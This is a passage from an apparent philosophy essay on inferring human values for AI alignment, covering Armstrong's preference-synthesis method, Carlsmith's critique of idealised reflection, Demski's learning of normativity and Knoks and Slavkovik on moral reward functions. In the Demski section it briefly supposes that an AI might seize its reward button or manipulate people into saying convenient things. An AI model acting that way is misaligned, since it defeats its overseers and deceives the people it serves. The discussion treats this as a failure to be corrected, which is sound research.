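We would usually dismiss the second explanation by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both parts of an explanation takes only two minus signs, so the sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are simpler than either:

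- She wants nothing, and would do the same things whatever she wanted.
- At each moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing.
- At each moment she wants to do anything except what she is doing, and always fails.

Each of these adds almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation needs much more detail. For instance, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

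Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are always longer. They support this partly by pointing out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation was a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation.

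People do judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We can't deduce these assumptions from observation alone, and they also vary. In one study the paper cites, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

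This problem is less serious for the society than it sounds. Believers in the Welfare, Priority and Rights codes can all assume that people don't always choose what they like least, and this weak assumption rules out the most absurd explanations of their choices. But it doesn't settle how to separate smaller mistakes from real preferences. If people who say they care about the worst-off rarely give money to the poor, they may be weak-willed, or they may care less than they say. The Priority code does better if they are weak-willed.

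### Building a ranking from one person's preferences

Stuart Armstrong has also proposed a way to combine a person's preferences into a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), an AI would do most of the work of inferring preferences, while people would supply the right assumptions. Armstrong wants the utility function to guide AI systems, but it is also a cardinal ranking of outcomes, which the society needs.

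Armstrong starts with *partial preferences*, which are comparisons someone makes in her mind between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. We can't identify them from her behaviour, but we might from facts about how her brain models the world. Armstrong accepts that counting these comparisons as her preferences is itself a normative assumption, which facts about the brain don't force us to make.

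The method then runs roughly as follows:

1. Collect her partial preferences, using short hypothetical questions to fill the gaps. Long ones might create preferences she didn't have.
2. Extend each preference to all outcomes. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a dislike of violence in general.
3. Put the preferences on a common scale, and weight each by how strongly she holds it.
4. Raise or lower the weights according to her meta-preferences.
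5. Combine the results. Armstrong adds up preferences about the world. For preferences about what kind of person to be, he suggests a "soft minimum", which stays close to the lowest score, so that great courage can't easily make up for a complete lack of honesty.

Suppose Nadia, a member of the society, gives a weight of 2 to total welfare, 2 to the worst-off and 1 to avoiding rights violations. She also wishes she cared more about the worst-off, and we let this meta-preference raise their weight to 3. Each measure runs from 0 for the worst of the three outcomes to 1 for the best.

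| Code | Total welfare | Worst-off | Few violations | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare code | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.93 |
| Priority code | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 2.57 | 3.57 |
| Rights code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Nadia's meta-preference changes the winner from the Rights code to the Priority code, but if it had added less than about 0.43 to the weight, the Rights code would still have won. She may have a view about how much her wish should count, but that view is another meta-preference, and we would have to decide how much it should count too.

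In such conflicts, Armstrong lets a meta-preference affect only preferences below it. Higher-level preferences don't automatically override lower ones, so a vague wish to be more consistent needn't outweigh a strong love for a particular person. Some people also have preferences about the method itself. For example, a philosopher might want abstract principles to count for more than feelings about cases. Armstrong would combine all such preferences by his standard method, then use the result to adjust how the method treats everything lower down. He would therefore start with the standard method even for someone who rejects it.

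Some preferences refer to themselves and don't fit into these levels. For example, "simple preferences should count for less" is itself a simple preference. Many people would also reject any list of "their" values that a machine had worked out, just because it came from a machine. Armstrong has no full solution to this.

### What the designer decides

Nadia supplies the preferences, but whoever designs the method makes choices at nearly every step.

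| Part of the method | What the designer decides |
|---|---|
| Source | That comparisons in people's minds are their preferences |
| Questions | Which hypothetical situations are normal enough for an answer to count |
| Timing | Whether to use her preferences today or an average over a longer period |
| Common scale | What counts as 0 and what counts as 1 |
| Meta-preferences | How far each one can change the weights below it |
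| Combination | Which preferences to add up and which to protect with a soft minimum |
| Final check | Which results are too disastrous to accept |

Armstrong acknowledges this. He hopes most of the choices won't matter much, because he wants an adequate result rather than a perfect one. If Nadia strongly prefers that nobody be killed, that preference will count against killing however the designer combines it with the others. This is a reasonable defence against disasters, but it helps less in choosing between the Priority code and the Rights code, since neither is a disaster and small changes in the weights can reverse their order.

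The methods are also provisional. Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and after working through it he thought there might be a cleaner way to combine those preferences.

Others doubt that a single score is the right goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences don't capture the rich meaning of human values, and that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. If Nadia thinks that no amount of welfare can be compared with a rights violation, the common scale in step 3 misrepresents her view whatever weights are chosen.

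### An example from population ethics

Armstrong illustrates his method with population ethics, which compares worlds with different numbers of people. He imagines someone who has hardly thought about the subject but vaguely favours the greatest total welfare and also likes equality. She has many judgements about good and bad societies, drawn from history, films and novels. Her one relevant meta-preference is for simple theories. We can follow his reasoning with invented weights of 3 for total welfare, 3 for equality, 4 for her judgements about cases and 2 for simplicity.

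The AI predicts how she would respond to some well-known arguments. The mere addition argument begins with a happy population and adds people whose lives are barely worth living, without harming anyone. This seems to make the world no worse. If we then share welfare equally and increase the total, the world seems to get better. Repeating these steps leads to Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one that flourishes. She accepts the steps but hates the conclusion.

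The argument offers her a simple theory, so her liking for simplicity favours it. But it works only for someone thinking in terms of total welfare, because a believer in equality would object to adding people who are worse off than everyone else. Total welfare and equality have the same weight, so half of simplicity's 2 points go to total welfare, which rises to 4. Armstrong thinks that the theory that best fits her judgements about cases would mostly give priority to the worse-off, with some complications. The result is

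4 × total welfare + 3 × equality + 4 × fit with her judgements,

with each measured from 0 to 1.

Armstrong points out that he could have done this in a different order. He tested the argument on her liking for total welfare and her liking for equality separately. If he had combined her preferences first and tested the argument on the combination, it would have failed, and total welfare would have kept its weight of 3. Three invented worlds show what difference this makes:

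| World | Total welfare | Equality | Fit with judgements | Argument tested first | Preferences combined first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Flourishing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Mixed | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 7.3 |

The Mixed world wins either way, which supports Armstrong's view that his method will tend to favour compromises and rule out worlds that sacrifice most of what she cares about. But if she can choose only between the Crowded world and the Flourishing one, the order of the steps determines which one wins, and she has no view about the order. Armstrong tested the argument first because he thinks it sounds persuasive even to people whose combined preferences should lead them to reject it. He chose these arguments because philosophers find them important, and other arguments might have influenced her differently.

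The common scale causes trouble too. Armstrong sets 0 and 1 at the worst and best results the person could bring about. A critic objected that two people with identical values would then get different rankings if one was more powerful. Armstrong replied that the scale is meant to measure how much the person's actions could affect the satisfaction of each preference. That explains the choice, but it would be odd if Nadia's moral views changed because she was elected mayor.

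### Settling values too soon

Critics of Armstrong's theory of human values also worry about acting on it before philosophers have made more progress. Suppose it is objectively true that only happiness matters. A compromise among people's present preferences would devote only a small part of the world's resources to happiness. That would be a terrible waste, and it could be permanent if a powerful AI put the compromise into effect. The critics think it would be safer to keep our options open, and perhaps to slow the race to build such systems so that nobody has to choose in a hurry. One of them also thinks many people's meta-preferences are seriously mistaken. If there is one true morality, people whose meta-preferences lead them to different values can't all be right.

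Armstrong doubts that there is one true morality, but says he would defer to a compelling argument for one. He would also give less weight to meta-preferences that people hold confidently but in ignorance. Since the future could be very large, he thinks there will be room to satisfy many different values to a high degree.

His last point is plausible if each value can be satisfied with a limited amount of resources. It fails for the view the critic asked about, that more happiness is always proportionately better. Giving less weight to ignorant meta-preferences also requires someone to recognise ignorance about values, which isn't like recognising a mistake about chemistry. Armstrong's method corrects preferences that rest on factual errors, but he accepts that an evil person's utility function will be evil.

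It also produces one ranking per person. If Nadia's neighbour ends up with the Rights code, the society still has to combine the two rankings. Armstrong leaves this for other work, though he suggests first removing people's preferences for harming others. Most people would agree with removing them, but that is a moral judgement from outside the method.

### What we would value after ideal reflection

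If Nadia's present preferences are too confused or uninformed to rely on, we could ask what she *would* value if she knew more and had thought it through. On a popular view that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls idealising subjectivism, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would value it after an ideal process of reflection.

The view explains how people can be wrong about their own values. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Carlsmith also imagines Cindy, who wants to raise average welfare but would aim at total welfare if she knew the counterintuitive implications of her theory. Both could find out that they were mistaken without discovering an objective moral truth.

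Carlsmith finds the view attractive but argues that it can't provide an authoritative standard. One difficulty is *circularity*, which arises when we ask who chooses the ideal conditions. There seem to be three possible answers.

The conditions might be the same for everyone, such as having full information. But information doesn't determine how much weight Nadia should give to total welfare and how much to the worst-off. She and her neighbours already agree on every prediction. A being with full information would also be very unlike her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that pass light around in complicated patterns. This being says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead, but can't explain why in terms Carlsmith could understand. He may have discovered something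 wonderful, or something may have gone wrong along the way, and by hypothesis there is no independent truth about value that could settle which.

Nadia might choose the conditions herself, as she is now. But she may be torn about how to reflect, just as she is torn about what to value. This answer also makes her present views about reflection immune from criticism, though they may be as ill-informed as her other views. And it gives her meta-preferences an authority that needs explaining. If a man wants his colleague to suffer and also wishes he didn't want this, both attitudes are desires, and calling one higher doesn't show that it should override the other.

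We can't leave the choice of conditions to Nadia's idealised self, the one remaining option, because we need the conditions to know who that self is. The requirement that she merely approve of the process after going through it would be far too easy to satisfy. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing, since she thinks it showed her how important paperclips are. The same weakness let the Obedience code pass its own test.

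Another difficulty is *indeterminacy*. Suppose Nadia would settle on the Priority code if she spent a year in the society's poorest district and then a year in its courts, but on the Rights code if she did these in the opposite order. She ends up with the same information either way, and nothing about her present values makes one order correct. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no false statements and turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it.

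One reply is that different processes might converge if they went on long enough. If Nadia would end up with the Priority code after any sensible process, we needn't decide which process is ideal. Nobody knows whether people's values would converge. Some people think we should assume they would, since if they don't, no outcome is more correct than another and we lose nothing. But a person with firm convictions, such as a deep concern for the worst-off, does have something to lose, because the process she relies on might lead her to abandon them.

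Carlsmith also considers tolerating the indeterminacy. Many useful concepts have vague boundaries, and almost none of his plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks. This reply partly works. Idealised selves who agree on little else could still rule out the Acceptance code, and if they all preferred one of the two remaining codes, the society could choose that one. If they split between the Priority code and the Rights code, the society would need a rule for choosing among the selves.

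The last difficulty is *passivity*. Suppose Nadia has gone through the whole process and now has full information. Under the theory, she ought to do whatever she would choose with full information. But she already has it and is still trying to choose, so this doesn't help her decide. She can't defer to a better-informed self, because she is already the self whose choice is supposed to settle what she ought to do.

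Versions of the view that rely on desires partly avoid this problem, since desires can arise without anyone choosing them. But Nadia has conflicting desires, so at some point she still has to decide. Carlsmith concludes that we partly create our values by making such choices, and that we should treat our idealised selves as advisers. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like the villain Voldemort. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self's values.

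That may be a good way for one person to live, but it doesn't give the society a ranking. Nadia and her neighbour could consult their advisers and then choose different codes without either of them misreading a shared standard.

### Feedback at every level

Abram Demski, a researcher in AI safety, accepts that no standard is final and tries to build a learning system around this. He models it on how children learn a language. Some ways of speaking are correct and others aren't, but no known set of rules fully defines correct usage. People's sentences don't define it either, because they include mistakes, and neither do their judgements about sentences, which are sometimes wrong. Children still learn to speak well, and even to notice other people's errors.

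Demski wants AI systems to learn what they ought to do in a similar way. A person might tell a system that an answer was bad, that it took her instructions too literally, or that it drew the wrong lesson from earlier corrections. Each comment addresses a different level, and any of them may be mistaken. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he explains why learning about values isn't enough by itself. If we have a system learn what we care about because we don't know how to specify it exactly, we still have to specify what counts as learning it well, and an imperfect specification can also cause serious problems. He proposes representing uncertainty at all the levels and reducing it over time.

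Because there is no highest level and people can give only limited feedback, the system has to apply what it learns at one level to others. For instance, if it learns that people often leave out what seems obvious to them, it can use this to interpret both their instructions and their comments on how it interprets instructions.

Feedback on the reasoning matters because a system can do well for bad reasons. The most accurate theory of its rewards may be that they come from someone pressing a button, which would give it a reason to seize the button. It might also conclude that whatever people say they value is what they value, and manipulate them into saying something convenient. People could tell it that both ways of thinking are wrong, even if it hasn't acted on them.

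Demski's test for such a system is that we shouldn't be able to describe a better one. If we could, we could tell the system, and it would take this into account. This response to the regress is appealing because it leaves every rule open to correction. But the test relies on what *we* would consider better, and the society's members disagree about that. The system also needs some initial way of learning from feedback, and a bad enough one could lead it to misread every correction.

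Critics also raise practical doubts. People thinking abstractly often miss things they would notice immediately in a particular case, so their feedback may get worse at higher levels. Learning at every level may also be unnecessary if a system with a roughly correct idea of being helpful would do well enough.

The society could follow Demski's approach by ranking the outcomes provisionally and staying willing to revise the ranking, its reasons for revising it, and so on. This is much like reflective equilibrium, but with more explicit attention to the rules for revision. It would protect the society against locking in an early mistake. But when the society adopts a code, it has to use the ranking it has reached by then, which depends on where it started and whose corrections it accepted.

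### Scoring AI systems by their results

Developers of AI systems already compare training methods by their results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training models with people's judgements, observes that in practice researchers study such methods by how well the models perform at specific skills, rather than by how closely they match specific values. If developers chose among written lists of principles in the same way, they would select the list that produced the most skilful model, which might not be the best list morally.

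In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask when we can call a trained system's behaviour moral. They argue that a policy is morally best only relative to a moral reward function, which must be distinct from the rewards for the system's other goals. A high score on another reward function shows that the policy is good at getting that reward.

They apply this to earlier work by David Abel and colleagues, in which a system doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. It can act at once or ask someone first. Baking scores 1 if baking is ethical, and killing three people scores 3 if killing is ethical. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, the wrong action scores 0 and asking doesn't lower the score. The expected score is 0.5 for always baking, 1.5 for always killing and 2 for asking first. Abel and colleagues regard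 asking first as the sensible policy. But if the answer is that killing is ethical, the system will kill three people, and that will be the right action under the reward function. Asking tells the system which action the function rewards, but doesn't test whether the function is a good one.

In another experiment, Noothigattu and colleagues taught a system to play the video game Pac-Man without eating ghosts, although eating a frightened ghost normally earns 200 points. The system inferred a penalty for eating ghosts from examples of good behaviour, then combined the resulting policy with one that maximised points. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the inferred rewards mix the aims of the game with the intended moral penalty. The experiment has no separate moral standard, so it gives no principled basis for calling the system's behaviour moral.

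Knoks and Slavkovik are more favourable to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2026), who give a system a separate reward function for each value and rank the values in a fixed order. The system maximises the highest value first, and uses each lower value only to choose among policies that tie on all the values above it. Knoks and Slavkovik mainly object that the order never changes. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

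Such a system would choose among the three codes using only its top-ranked value, because no two of the codes tie on total welfare, the position of the worst-off or the number of violations. Whoever decided which value came first would therefore determine which code it chose.
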